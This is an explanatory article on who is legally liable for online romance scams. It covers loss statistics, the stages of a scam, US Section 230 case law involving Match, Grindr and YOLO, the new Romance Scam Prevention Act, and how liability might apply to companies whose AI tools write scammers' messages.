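# Liability for online romance scams and what it implies for companies that deploy AI

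## What is a romance scam, and which companies does it pass through?

A romance scam is a fraud in which someone feigns romantic interest online to get money, often under a false identity. It differs from an impersonation scam, in which the fraudster poses as a real person or organisation the victim trusts, such as her bank. The victim of an impersonation scam can check the story by contacting the real person or organisation, but a romance scam victim often can't because the scammer has invented the person he claims to be.

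Police rarely catch the fraudster, so the law deals mainly with intermediaries, the companies whose services the fraud passes through. These are dating sites, social networks, banks and, lately, AI providers. Some countries make an intermediary refund the victim. Others make it warn the victim or remove the scammer, and in some circumstances it doesn't have to do anything. Companies whose AI tools can write the scammer's messages now face a similar question about what they must do.

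### How much victims lose

Americans filed over 70,000 reports of romance scams for 2025 with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and reported losses of $1.47 billion, according to Shiel (2026) in *New US law requires dating apps to include warnings on romance scams*. The FTC (2026) reported that losses rose 22% and that the loss per person was $2,020. The $2,020 is evidently a median, since $1.47 billion across 70,000 reports averages about $21,000. So a typical victim loses about $2,000, and a minority who lose far more account for most of the money.

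The FBI's separate complaints centre, IC3, counted $929 million in reported losses under "Confidence/Romance" in 2025 and $8.6 billion under investment fraud. These categories overlap, because many romance scams now end on a fake investment site and a victim could reasonably file under either.

British figures differ by more. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade body, reports £39.2 million lost to romance scams in 2025 across 6,335 cases, both records. The police total in Report Fraud's *Romance fraud costs UK victims £102 million as cases rise sharply* is more than two and a half times as large, from 10,784 reports with an average loss of £9,500. The bank figure covers only transfers that customers made and their banks later confirmed as fraud. The police take reports from anyone, and their total presumably includes money sent as cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency.

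All of these totals depend on victims reporting the fraud, and most do not. The FTC (2025) used two studies to estimate how much is missing. One used surveys and found that 4.8% of fraud victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints organisation. The other searched the complaints database for the names of victims from nine FTC cases. It found that 2.0% of victims had complained where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% where it was over $1,000.

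The FTC then scaled up the losses reported for 2024. At a 2.0% reporting rate, $154 million of small losses becomes about $7.7 billion. At 6.7%, $12.6 billion of larger losses becomes about $188 billion, and the total for all kinds of fraud reaches $195.9 billion. The estimate is weakest for losses of $10,000 or more, which make up 93% of the reported money, because none of the nine cases had an average loss that large. If everyone who lost that much complained, the total would fall to $31.3 billion, so one unknown reporting rate changes the estimate by a factor of six. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (Novak, 2026) reports a similar spread in the newest estimate, from $13.5 billion to $119.5 billion for Americans aged 60 and over in 2025.

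Those ranges cover all fraud, and romance scams may well be under-reported more than most, because victims who still believe in the relationship don't know there is anything to report. UK Finance notes that people can take years to realise they have been scammed, so many of the cases that banks logged in 2025 began well before that year.

### The stages, and who can see them

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the best inside account, based on interviews with 145 people from scam operations in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, most of them trafficking victims forced to do the job. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers and money launderers. These operations specialise in "romance-baiting", in which the supposed lover steers the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. In the older kind of romance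 scam, the lover asks for help with a crisis, such as a visa problem or a medical bill. Both kinds work in much the same way until the request for money.

| Stage | Company involved | What it can see | What it can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False profile | Dating site or social network | Sign-up details, photos, device and location | Check identity, refuse or ban the account |
| Match and first messages | Dating site or social network | Whom the account contacts, what it writes, complaints from members | Ban the account, warn its contacts |
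| Move to a private app | Messaging service | Phone numbers and timing, but not the text if it is encrypted end to end | Close a number after complaints |
| Weeks of trust-building | Messaging service; AI provider, if the scammer uses one | The AI provider can see the scammer's instructions and drafts | Refuse requests, close the customer's account |
| Requests for money and payment | Victim's bank | Amount, recipient, the customer's usual habits | Question, delay or refuse the payment |
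| Receipt and laundering | Recipient's bank, cryptocurrency exchange | A new account, with money arriving and leaving quickly | Freeze the funds, close the account |

Setting up the profile is cheap. Workers told Gressel and colleagues that they used bought identities, which typically cost $70 to $100 each. Identity checks are of limited help because a real person takes them. According to a Joint Economic Committee (2025) letter to Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, the company's head of trust and safety, Yoel Roth, called Tinder's selfie check "pretty simple for a human to pass". He also said that Match had received thousands of selfies with similar backgrounds, probably from one scam compound. The company could notice this pattern, which no single member could have seen.

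In the letter, Senators Margaret Hassan and Marsha Blackburn also asked Match for the number of messages and matches for each suspect group of accounts, the median time from an account's creation to its detection and removal, and the revenue from members who had just been in touch with such accounts. It is a fair list of what a dating company can measure. Social media is a more common starting point for romance scams than dating services, though. Nearly 60% of Americans who reported losing money to a romance scam in 2025 told the FTC that it began on social media.

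In the first few conversations, the worker finds out the target's age, job, family and investment experience, and the team drops anyone who looks poor or wary. They then invite promising targets to move to an encrypted app, supposedly for privacy. This moves the conversation from the company best placed to understand it to one that usually cannot read it. *Romance Scam Prevention Act*, a summary by the Office of Rep. Valadao of a US bill that has since become law, describes how the victim then keeps talking to the fraudster elsewhere, unaware that the dating service has deleted his account.

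Most of the labour in a romance scam goes into building trust. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff only found targets and talked to them, using scripts and playbooks. The conversations lasted weeks or months, with a deepfake or a hired stand-in for the occasional video call. Senior staff took over only to extract money. An AI provider whose tool drafts these messages could in principle read them, but a scammer's affectionate message looks much like anyone else's.

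The first payments are usually small. British romance scams in 2025 involved 9.7 payments on average, the most of any scam type that UK Finance tracks, and the average payment was roughly £640. On a fake investment site, the victim sees her balance grow and can often make a real withdrawal early on. When she tries to withdraw more later, the scammers invent fees or freeze her account, and demand another payment each time.

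UK Finance argues that banks have few ways to stop a romance scam. A check that the recipient's name matches the account will catch a criminal who has substituted his own details for a solicitor's. It doesn't help when the victim trusts the person she is paying, and that trust also makes her likely to click through a warning. UK Finance represents banks that want technology firms to share the cost of fraud, which is a reason to discount its argument a little. A bank could also have questioned the victim at each of the nearly ten payments.

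The launderers then pass the money through a chain of accounts, some of which belong to "money mules", people who let criminals use their accounts. Banks can stop the money if they learn of the fraud in time. The FTC describes an FBI program that alerts banks to recent frauds, and that in 2024 froze $469 million of the $651.5 million at stake in 2,651 incidents. Someone had reported the fraud in those cases, whereas a romance scam victim often doesn't know there is a fraud to report.

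### An invented victim

Carol, an invented victim who lives in Leeds, meets "Mark" on a dating app. After a week he suggests moving to a private messaging app. Two months later he says he has trouble with a contract overseas and asks for help. Carol sends him £20,000 in four transfers of £5,000 from her British bank to accounts at other British banks, and then £10,000 to an account abroad. By the time she realises she has been scammed, Mark has disappeared. His messages came from an AI persona service he subscribed to, which lets a customer choose a name, an age and a life story and then writes replies in that character. The service also has honest customers, and it runs on a language model that it rents from a larger AI company.

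Carol's claim against Mark is easy to state, since he lied to her for money, but collecting from him is difficult. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of the people behind these scams are ever caught, and the person who typed the messages may be a trafficked worker with no assets.

Public agencies also struggle to pursue scammers abroad. According to the FTC's testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), gathering evidence abroad can require hiring foreign lawyers and asking a foreign court for help, which the court may refuse. Many countries will not enforce a judgment that includes civil penalties, and the threat of a civil case does not always deter someone already willing to commit crimes. The agency has brought roughly 150 cross-border cases in two decades, while it received 3 million fraud reports in 2025 alone.

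The FTC has made it a priority to pursue American companies that unlawfully help foreign schemes. It gives the example of Paddle, a British payment processor with an American subsidiary, which agreed to pay $5 million over allegations that it had collected card payments for tech-support scammers in Cyprus. Victims also pursue companies, because the dating app, the bank and the persona service can all be found, have money, and could change how they work.

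The better argument for making a company pay is that it could have prevented the loss more cheaply than Carol could. Being easy to find is a poor reason on its own, because none of the three companies deceived her, and honest customers bear part of the cost of extra checks, delays and refunds. The intermediaries disagree about which of them could have prevented the loss most cheaply. UK Finance stresses that 66% of cases in which a customer was tricked into a bank transfer begin online. But by its own figures, those cases account for only 32% of the money lost, and nobody could establish where the fraud behind another 24% began.

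### The legal terms

Much of the law on payments depends on who gave the instruction. An unauthorised payment is one that somebody else makes from the victim's account, as when a thief steals Carol's password and empties her account. An authorised payment is one that the account holder made or agreed to, even if a fraudster tricked her into it. All of Carol's payments to Mark were authorised. In Britain, what happened to her is called an authorised push payment (APP) scam, because she "pushed" the money out by bank transfer.

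Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A shop that leaves spilt oil on the floor all afternoon is liable to a customer who slips on it. To win a negligence claim against her bank, Carol would have to show that the bank owed her a duty of care and what a careful bank would have done. Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of fault. If a defective kettle burns its owner, the manufacturer may have to pay even if it took every precaution. Under strict liability, Carol would not have to prove what the bank ought to have noticed.

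Secondary liability is liability for helping or enabling someone else's wrong. A man who lends his van to burglars, knowing what they want it for, may be liable for the burglary. His liability depends largely on that knowledge, and the same would be true of the persona service in Carol's case. The case against the service would be much stronger if its staff had read Mark's instructions and kept taking his subscription payments.

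Immunity blocks a claim even if the claimant could otherwise have proved it. For example, a foreign ambassador who causes a crash by driving carelessly generally cannot be sued for it in the country where he is posted. The immunity that matters most for dating sites is Section 230, the 1996 US law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what others post.

### Developers, deployers and the ways AI comes in

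Laws on AI usually divide responsibility between a developer, which builds an AI model or system, and a deployer, which uses the system in its own work or in a service it offers to others. In Carol's case, the developer is the company that built the language model, and the persona service is a deployer.

The European Union's AI Act instead defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. Mark defrauds people for a living, so he could be the deployer. The persona service would more naturally be a "provider", the Act's word for a company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. In American debate, "deployer" often means the company offering the AI product. A duty on deployers to tell people that they are talking to a machine might therefore bind the persona service under one statute, but only the criminal,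 who will ignore it, under another.

It also matters who is using the AI. Mark used a general tool that other people use honestly, and the company that provides it never dealt with Carol. To bring a claim against that company, she would have to explain why it should be liable for a customer's lie. Gressel and colleagues found scam compounds already using language models, and most of the work there is scripted conversation of the kind these models do well.

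A business can also run the persona itself. Suppose the dating app had been short of men, had filled the gap with AI characters that claimed to be human, and had charged Carol for each message. The company would have made the false statements and kept the money, so Carol could sue it for its own deception and would not need to rely on secondary liability for an outsider's fraud.

The AI may also be working for the victim. An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for its user, such as answering messages and paying bills. If Carol had given an agent access to her bank account, Mark might have fooled it into sending him £5,000 while she was asleep. Nobody would have deceived Carol herself or stolen her password. She would have given the agent permission to make payments but would not have known about this one, so it is unclear whether the payment would count as authorised.

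## Why were American dating sites rarely liable for the scammers they hosted?

American dating sites have rarely had to pay for what scammers did to their members, mainly because Section 230 gives the sites immunity. That immunity usually ends a lawsuit before anyone examines whether the site was careless. In 2022 a judge even applied it to sales emails that a dating company had sent in its own name.

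### What Section 230 protects

Section 230 bars courts from treating the provider of an "interactive computer service", which means practically any website or app, as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another" person or company. It overrides conflicting state laws, so a victim can't avoid it by suing for negligence under state law. It doesn't limit federal criminal law or intellectual property law, and since 2018 it has had an exception for certain sex trafficking claims.

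Before 1996, a publisher that edited its pages was liable for whatever it left in them. A New York court applied that rule to an online message board because it had deleted some offensive posts but not others. Sites therefore had to choose between moderating, with liability for anything they missed, and leaving everything up. Congress wanted them to moderate, so in 1996 it removed that liability. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, recounts this history in *Estate of Bride v. YOLO Tech., Inc.* (2024). A dating site that bans ninety scammers and overlooks ten isn't liable as the publisher of what the ten wrote. The same is true of a site that bans nobody, because this part of the statute doesn't require a site to moderate.

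Courts generally ask three questions, and a company has immunity if the answer to each is yes:

- Does it provide or use an interactive computer service?
- Would the claim treat it as the publisher or speaker of the content?
- Did somebody else provide that content?

Dating sites clearly provide such a service, so the dispute is over whether a claim treats the site as a publisher and who provided the content. A company can't claim the immunity for content that it helped to create or develop. Courts often decide this by asking whether the company contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. This test matters more now that companies such as Meta offer AI tools for making advertisements.

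To decide whether a claim treats a company as a publisher, the Ninth Circuit looks at the source of the duty the company allegedly broke and what the company would have to do to comply. The immunity applies if the company could comply only by monitoring or removing what users post, but the claim may go ahead if it could also comply in another way.

### FTC v. Match Group

Match Group's Match.com let anyone set up a free profile, but only subscribers could read messages. When a man wrote to a woman with a free profile, Match emailed her to say that she had "caught his eye" and to ask whether he could "be the one".

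The FTC sued Match in September 2019. The agency's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2019) alleged that scammers, including people running phishing and extortion schemes as well as romance scams, made up as many as 25 to 30% of the people who registered each day between 2013 and mid-2018. According to the FTC, Match's analysis found that over roughly two years to May 2018, customers bought 499,691 subscriptions within 24 hours of an email advertising a fraudulent message. Some of those customers would presumably have subscribed anyway, so the number is an upper limit on the sales the emails produced within 24 hours.

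The more damaging allegation was that Match treated paying and non-paying members differently. When Match flagged an account as a likely fraud, it withheld the account's emails to subscribers until it had finished its review, but delivered those to free members immediately, along with the invitation to subscribe. Match later confirmed that about 87.8% of the accounts whose messages it had withheld were fraudulent. Over the same two years, about 2.25 million free members received some 4 million messages that Match would have withheld if they had been subscribers, and more than 250,000 of those members subscribed within a day.

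If Match hadn't finished its review, a new subscriber could read the scammer's message and reply to it. If Match had already deleted the account, she saw that the profile was "unavailable". When customers complained about this, Match replied that the member might have temporarily hidden his profile.

The FTC claimed that the emails were deceptive, because they presented likely fraudsters as people interested in a relationship, and that Match acted unfairly by exposing new subscribers to accounts it already suspected. The agency argued that Section 230 did not protect Match because the claims concerned Match's own advertising, not anything a scammer had written. It relied on Anthony v. Yahoo, an earlier case in which a customer accused Yahoo of inventing dating profiles to keep people subscribed.

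Judge Ed Kinkeade, of the federal court in Dallas, dismissed both claims on 24 March 2022. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Quick Links from the Past Year, Part 7 (Section 230)* sets out his reasoning at some length. He held that the harmful content was the scammer's message, written by a user, and that Match's email merely announced it. He considered email notifications "content-neutral tools" that help users communicate. He also held that the FTC was objecting to how Match screened accounts and whether it warned people about them, and that this is a publisher's work. He distinguished Anthony because the FTC hadn't accused Match of creating fake accounts, or of sending the emails only when a flagged account had written.

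Global Dating Insights' *Match Group Avoid $844 Million Fine For Defrauding Customers* reported that the order also stopped the FTC from recovering $844 million in alleged losses. Section 230 can't have been the reason, because that part of the order covered claims that the judge allowed to continue as well as the two he dismissed, according to the docket on PacerMonitor, a court records site.

### Problems with the Match ruling

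The judge's view of which content did the harm is hard to defend. A scammer's first message might be just a friendly hello. Match's email announcing it misled the recipient by presenting him as a suitor and leaving out that the company had flagged his account. An alert that a message has arrived is arguably neutral, but Match's line "could he be the one?" is a sales pitch.

Match sent the emails automatically after any message, whoever had sent it, which distinguishes the case from one about invented profiles. But the FTC alleged that Match's systems already distinguished flagged accounts from others, since Match withheld the flagged accounts' messages from subscribers. The judge also quoted an older case on the impossibility of screening millions of postings. That is a good reason to protect a site that hasn't looked at an account, but Match had already looked at these accounts and suspected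 them.

He had a stronger basis for dismissing the claim about exposing new subscribers to suspected fraudsters. Deciding whether to deliver a user's message is close to the core of what a publisher does, and the obvious remedy was for Match to withhold more messages. He also cited a separate part of Section 230 that protects a company's efforts to restrict objectionable material, but this reason was weaker because the FTC's complaint was about messages that Match had chosen not to restrict.

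Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, the FTC would have had a better argument about the emails, because Match could have complied by rewording them, or by not sending them for flagged accounts, without removing any messages. The argument might still have failed, because Judge Kinkeade took his view of notifications from a Ninth Circuit case, Dyroff v. Ultimate Software.

The law professor Eric Goldman, who writes the Technology & Marketing Law Blog and usually defends the immunity, called the Texas ruling a "surprisingly bad loss" for the FTC. He notes that in May 2024 an Ohio appeals court, in Jones v. Russell, refused to let Match Group use Section 230 against claims about its own marketing. *Court Says Section 230 Immunity Bars Certain FTC False Advertising Claims*, a post on the law firm blog Advertising Law Updates, concluded that the Texas ruling might protect some material that marketers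 write themselves, if they base it on what others provide.

The FTC's other claims continued for three more years. As the two sides prepared for trial in May 2025, Match asked the judge to exclude evidence about the claims he had dismissed. Match settled in August for $14 million. The FTC's *Proposed Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) covers a "six-month guarantee" of finding someone special, cancellation, and the treatment of customers who dispute a bill, but not messages from flagged accounts. Inside Privacy, another law firm's blog, lists the scam emails first among the allegations in the settled case, which could give the impression that the $14 million was partly for them.

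Match neither admitted nor denied the allegations. In a statement quoted by Texas Lawbook, it said that the practices had either ended years earlier or been mischaracterised by the FTC. The FTC itself said the scam emails ended in mid-2018, before it sued. No trial tested the agency's claims about the emails, and the case settled before any appeals court had reviewed the 2022 ruling.

### The Grindr cases

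People who sued a dating app over harm its users caused have fared no better. Matthew Herrick's ex-boyfriend put fake profiles of him on Grindr, a dating app for gay and bisexual men. More than a thousand people then contacted Herrick at home and at work expecting sex, according to Art Leonard Observations' *Herrick Loses 2nd Circuit Appeal in Grindr Cyberharassment Case*. Herrick said he had asked Grindr for help dozens of times.

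In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2018), Herrick argued that the app was a defective product, partly because it lacked adequate protection against impersonators. A judge in the Southern District of New York held that this claim depended on making Grindr responsible for what a user had created. The Second Circuit appeals court agreed in *Herrick v. Grindr LLC* (2019), but its ruling is a summary order and sets no precedent.

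Herrick's complaints made no difference to the outcome of the case. Some countries have notice and takedown rules, which require a service to remove unlawful content once told of it or risk liability or a penalty. Section 230 has no such condition, so a site generally keeps its immunity even if it ignores a report from a scam victim or from the person whose photographs the scammer stole.

The Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. Grindr Inc.* (2025) concerned a much graver harm. A 15-year-old boy in Canada signed up in 2019 by claiming to be over 18, and Grindr didn't check. He alleged that the app matched him over four days with four men who each raped him. Three of the men later received criminal sentences. The court held that matching people by location was a neutral feature, and that a duty to keep adults and children apart would require Grindr to monitor its users' communications. His sex trafficking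 claim failed because he hadn't plausibly alleged that Grindr knowingly took part in trafficking or knowingly benefited from it. The Supreme Court refused his petition, *John Doe, Petitioner v. Grindr Inc., et al.* (2025), on 14 October 2025, which left the Ninth Circuit's ruling in force but didn't endorse it.

The boy also argued that Grindr should have warned him, but the court found no duty to warn of "a general possibility of harm". It contrasted his case with Doe v. Internet Brands (2016), in which the court let a victim sue the owners of a modelling site for not warning her. Those owners had learned from an outside source that two men were using the site to lure women to fake auditions and rape them, while Grindr had no such specific knowledge.

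Oddly, this means a dating site may be legally safer if it discovers a romance scam itself than if an outsider reports it. A site may have to warn the members a particular fraud ring is targeting if the police tell it about the ring, but if it discovers the same ring through its own fraud review, it has a good argument that it needn't, because Judge Kinkeade treated Match's failure to disclose its own flags as an editorial decision.

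### Claims that get past the immunity

A company that makes a specific promise can be liable for breaking it. The leading example is Barnes v. Yahoo, from 2009. A woman's former boyfriend had posted a fake profile with nude pictures of her, and a Yahoo director promised over the phone to have it removed, but Yahoo did nothing. The Ninth Circuit barred her claim that Yahoo had been negligent in failing to remove the profile, but allowed her claim that Yahoo had broken its promise, because anyone who makes a promise has a duty to keep it, whether or not they are a publisher.

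The court applied the same reasoning in Bride v. YOLO. YOLO was an add-on to Snapchat that let teenagers send each other anonymous messages. The company told users that it would ban people for "inappropriate usage" and reveal the identity of anyone who sent harassing messages. The plaintiffs alleged that it never did either, and that its staff of no more than ten couldn't have policed ten million users. Carson Bride, one of the bullied teenagers, killed himself in 2020 after searching for a way to find out who was harassing him. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the claims that anonymity made the app a dangerous product, but not the claims that YOLO had misled its users.

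EPIC (2024), a privacy group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed this part of the decision. It argued that such claims don't place an impossible burden on companies, because they can keep their promises or not make them. Goldman disagreed in *When It Comes to Section 230, the Ninth Circuit is a Chaos Agent* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2024). He predicted that plaintiffs could now use almost any statement on a site to avoid the immunity, and that they would often still lose, after a more expensive case.

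He was right that the plaintiffs would lose this lawsuit. YOLO had stopped paying its lawyers, so nobody opposed the plaintiffs when the case returned to the trial court, but they still lost, according to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *The YOLO Remand Shows Why the 9th Circuit Should Stop Carving Up* (2026). The judge refused a default judgment in March 2026 and dismissed the case in May. The judge found terms such as "inappropriate usage" too vague to enforce, and read the statements as threats to bullies that victims had no good reason to treat as promises to them.

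Under these cases, a dating company that reassures its members in vague terms runs less risk than one that tells them exactly what it will do about scammers. In Doe v. Grindr, the boy relied on a statement that Grindr had designed the app to create a "safe and secure environment". The Ninth Circuit held that this was too general to enforce and merely described how Grindr moderated. EPIC is right that companies can avoid liability by not making promises, but avoiding promises does not make members any safer.

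The customers in N.Z. v. Fenix complained of something much closer to a romance scam. They paid OnlyFans, a subscription site, for access to models and the chance to message them. They alleged that management agencies had hired "chatters" to pose as the models, with scripts for extracting as much money as possible. Tushnet's *contract, 230, and lack of specificity defeat "chat scam" claims against OnlyFans* (2026) summarises a federal judge's May 2026 ruling in California.

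The judge held that Section 230 barred racketeering and video privacy claims against OnlyFans, because they were based only on the site carrying or failing to moderate the chatters' messages. Section 230 didn't bar claims about the site's own statements, such as its offer of a "direct message with this user" and its references to authentic relationships, but those claims failed for other reasons. The offer of direct messages wasn't in the terms of service, which stated that they were the entire agreement. The fraud claim failed because OnlyFans had disclosed that third parties might be involved. The customers also argued that OnlyFans had broken its promise to run the site with reasonable care, but the judge found that their argument would impose a duty to monitor that the site had never accepted.

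The agencies, which employed the chatters who did the impersonating, fared somewhat worse. The judge let a privacy claim against them proceed, on the theory that they had shown the chatters what each customer had revealed about himself and which videos he had requested or watched.

People whose names or photographs appear in fake profiles can try to avoid the immunity by suing under the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name and image. In Albert v. Tinder, a 2022 case in a Florida federal court, a plaintiff without a lawyer included such a claim in a suit over fake dating profiles. The judge found that Match and Tinder otherwise met the conditions for immunity, but that the right of publicity counts as intellectual property and so falls outside Section 230. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Publicity Rights Claim Isn't Preempted by Section 230*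 notes that courts disagree. The Ninth Circuit applies the immunity to intellectual property claims under state law, while the prevailing view elsewhere is that it doesn't apply. Even where the immunity doesn't apply, the plaintiff must still prove a violation of the right. The claim also belongs to the person whose name or photograph was used, so it doesn't help a victim who sent the scammer money.

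### The arguments for and against the immunity

EFF, a digital rights group that supported Grindr in the Doe case, argues that without Section 230 dating apps would censor more people to protect themselves. This is a serious concern for honest users who resemble scammers, such as someone who travels for work, writes in a second language and wants to move to another app quickly. The Match figures give a rough idea of the scale. If Match later confirmed fraud in 87.8% of the accounts whose messages it withheld, it did not confirm fraud in about one in eight. A site that feared a lawsuit over every scammer might well ban all such accounts as soon as it suspected them. But holding back messages for a short review harms honest members much less, and Match already did that for its subscribers.

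The other main argument is the cost of litigation. The claims against Match that survived in 2022 took another three years to settle, and the court file had passed 350 entries by then. A company of Match's size can afford that. A dating site with ten employees might have to settle a weak claim just to avoid the legal bills, so the chance of an early dismissal matters a lot to it. YOLO's collapse isn't good evidence for this, because Snapchat cut off its access within 48 hours of the lawsuit.

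EFF adds that victims can hold the actual wrongdoers responsible. In Doe v. Grindr, three of the four men were prosecuted. This argument is much weaker for romance scams, because the police rarely catch the fraudster.

Critics of the immunity argue that it removes companies' financial reason to prevent harm. CBS News' *Supreme Court rebuffs chance to evaluate scope of Section 230 legal shield* quotes Doe's lawyers, who call the law a goldmine for companies that "need not invest in providing safe products". It also reports that Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch have complained that social media companies use the law as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Grindr replied that it had only supplied the infrastructure through which users communicated.

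If the FTC's allegations are true, Match's commercial motives protected its subscribers but not its free members. No court had ordered Match to withhold suspicious messages from subscribers. It presumably did so because subscribers who meet scammers cancel. With free members it had the opposite incentive, since a scammer's message could lead them to subscribe. That incentive is the best argument for some liability, but it supports a fairly narrow rule. A company could be liable for profiting from an account it already suspects, but not for every scammer it fails to notice.

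### What Carol could claim from the dating app

Suppose an American company runs the app on which Carol met "Mark", and she sues it in California, as the Canadian boy did with Grindr. (An English court would apply its own law, which has no equivalent of Section 230.) She will almost certainly lose if she argues that the company should have spotted Mark and removed him. The same is true if she argues that it should have warned her, unless it had learned about Mark from an outside source such as the police. Congress has since addressed part of this problem with the Romance Scam Prevention Act, which requires dating services to send a fraud ban notification.

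She might have been a free member who subscribed after an email announcing Mark's interest. The Match ruling is against her on that point, though it doesn't bind a California judge. Even if she won, the most natural remedy would be a refund of her subscription rather than the £30,000, which she sent through her bank two months later, after talking to Mark on another company's app.

Her best claim is that the app broke a promise. Suppose it had told her that it would message her within a day of banning anyone she had matched with, then banned Mark in the second week and told her nothing. The promise is specific and made to her, and she could plausibly show that a warning would have stopped her from paying. The app's lawyers would look for a clause in its terms that excludes such promises, as OnlyFans' terms did. Few companies are likely to make a promise that precise.

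Even without Section 230 immunity, she would have to prove that the app was negligent or secondarily liable for Mark's fraud. Secondary liability became harder to prove after the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in Twitter v. Taamneh. Her case would be much stronger if the app had invented Mark itself, because Section 230 doesn't protect a company from liability for content it creates.

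## What must platforms now do to warn users and remove scammers?

From 20 October 2027, American dating services will have to warn members who received messages from an account the service has banned for suspected fraud. The new law doesn't require them to look for scammers or to ban the ones they find. Britain, the European Union and Singapore can make platforms remove fraudulent content, but regulators there have so far imposed few penalties related to fraud.

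### The Romance Scam Prevention Act

The Senate passed the Romance Scam Prevention Act unanimously in late September 2026, according to Shiel, and President Trump signed it on 20 October. *Four House Bills Presented to the President* (2026) lists it as H.R. 2481, which the House had passed in June 2025. If the Senate had amended the bill, the House would have had to vote on it again, and there is no sign that it did, so the law almost certainly keeps the House's wording.

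Under the bill from the Office of Rep. Valadao, a dating service must send a fraud ban notification to any member who has received a message from a banned member through the service. The notification must include:

- the banned member's username, and the last time the two exchanged a message on the service
- a statement that he may have been using a false identity or trying to defraud people
- a statement that members should not send each other money or personal financial information
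- advice on avoiding fraud, which can be a link
- contact details for customer service

The service must send the warning by email or text message unless the member has agreed to another channel, such as a notice inside the app. This rule is sensible because a victim who has moved to a private messaging app may no longer open the dating app.

The service must normally send the warning within 24 hours of the ban, but can take up to three days if it judges that the circumstances require it. If a law enforcement official asks for a delay because of an ongoing investigation, the service must hold the warning until the delay ends and then send it within three days. The Act sets no maximum for the delay and allows the official to extend it, so a victim could go on paying the scammer for months while the police investigate.

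The basic rule would have served Carol well. If the app had banned "Mark" in the second week, after he had persuaded her to stop using it, she would have received an email about him within days, more than a month before he first asked her for money. She might not have believed it, since Mark could have told her that a jealous ex had reported him. But the email would have been more specific than a bank's general message about scams, because it would have warned her about Mark himself.

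The Act applies only to services that introduce members to each other for dating, so it leaves out social networks, where most reported American romance scams begin. It also may not cover victims who have closed their accounts, which they have reason to do once they think they have found a partner. The Act requires services to notify "a member", but the part that protects companies from lawsuits lists "a former member" separately, so a service could argue that it needn't notify people who have left.

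### Who can sue, and who can't

The FTC will enforce the Act as if it were one of the agency's own rules on unfair or deceptive practices, which allows civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. State attorneys general can also sue in federal court on behalf of their residents. They must tell the FTC first, and they can't sue a company while the FTC has a case against it for the same violation.

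The Act doesn't give victims a right to sue over a missing warning, but it leaves state contract and tort law intact. A victim could therefore argue that a careful dating site would have warned her within the Act's deadlines. She would still have to overcome Section 230, which the Act doesn't amend.

A safe harbour prevents members, former members and banned members from suing a service over what it did to comply with the notification requirement. The Senate's companion bill, S. 841, originally protected services more broadly, barring civil claims by anyone over the manner, timing or contents of a notification, so a company could have relied on it even after sending a warning late. The Senate committee replaced that provision with the wording that the House also used, which protects only "action to comply". A service that sends no warning, or sends one after the deadline, would struggle to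 describe that as compliance.

The safe harbour most harms honest members whom a service bans by mistake. The service will tell everyone they wrote to that they may be frauds, and they can't sue over the notification. The Act also doesn't require the service to offer an appeal or a correction. Match Group's old review figures suggest that such mistakes won't be rare. But a service that feared defamation claims would probably ban fewer people or word its warnings so cautiously that nobody noticed them.

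The Act also overrides state laws on telling members about fraud bans, such as Vermont's. State rules for dating services on other subjects should survive, such as New Jersey's requirement that services disclose whether they run criminal background checks. According to *Dating sites discover all's not fair in love in New Jersey* (2026), Match Group agreed in September 2026 to pay $650,000 and change its practices to settle allegations that it had misled users about that screening.

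### The duty begins with a ban

A service imposes a "fraud ban" when it suspends or terminates a member's account because it judges there is a significant risk that the member will try to get money from another member by fraud. If the service never makes that judgment, it doesn't have to warn anyone. Even if ten victims reported the same man, the Act would require nothing until the service acted on their reports.

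A company that wanted to send fewer warnings could therefore search less thoroughly for scammers. It could also ban a scammer for something else, such as spam or a fake photograph, or leave the account open and show it to fewer people. A deliberately weak search would be difficult to prove, because the Act's test is what the service judged, not what it should have known.

It is hard to know how strong this incentive is before the Act takes effect. An email costs almost nothing to send, but a paying customer who receives one learns that the service introduced her to a criminal, and a service that bans many scammers will send many of these emails. However, customers also leave when they keep meeting scammers, and the safe harbour removes one of the legal risks of banning people. Small companies with little reputation to lose may be the most likely to respond badly. The best test would be to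 compare the numbers of fraud bans and spam bans before and after October 2027, but the Act doesn't require services to publish either number.

The FTC accused Match of telling new subscribers only that a deleted scammer's profile was "unavailable". The Act should at least stop that, because Match would now have to tell the subscriber why. The Act wouldn't have stopped Match from delivering the scammer's message while Match was still reviewing the account.

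### What the Match Group inquiry found

A week before the signing, the congressional Joint Economic Committee released the results of a year-long inquiry into Match Group by Senators Maggie Hassan and Marsha Blackburn. The senators had opened the inquiry with a letter citing a 2023 Pew survey, in which dating site users were over three times as likely to rate the companies "very bad" at removing fake accounts as "very good". Match handed over more than 670 pages of internal documents, according to *Casi 1,5 millones de estafadores hicieron match en las app de citas* (Bahamonde, 2026).

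The inquiry found that between January and September 2025, users of Tinder and Hinge matched with almost 1.5 million accounts that belonged to scammers or other bad actors. Inland News Today's *Romance scammers are getting harder to catch. The consequences are costly* (2026) reports that nearly 500,000 of those accounts went on to exchange contact details with someone. The second number is more useful for understanding romance scams because exchanging contact details is how scammers get their targets off the app, though it is not a count of victims.

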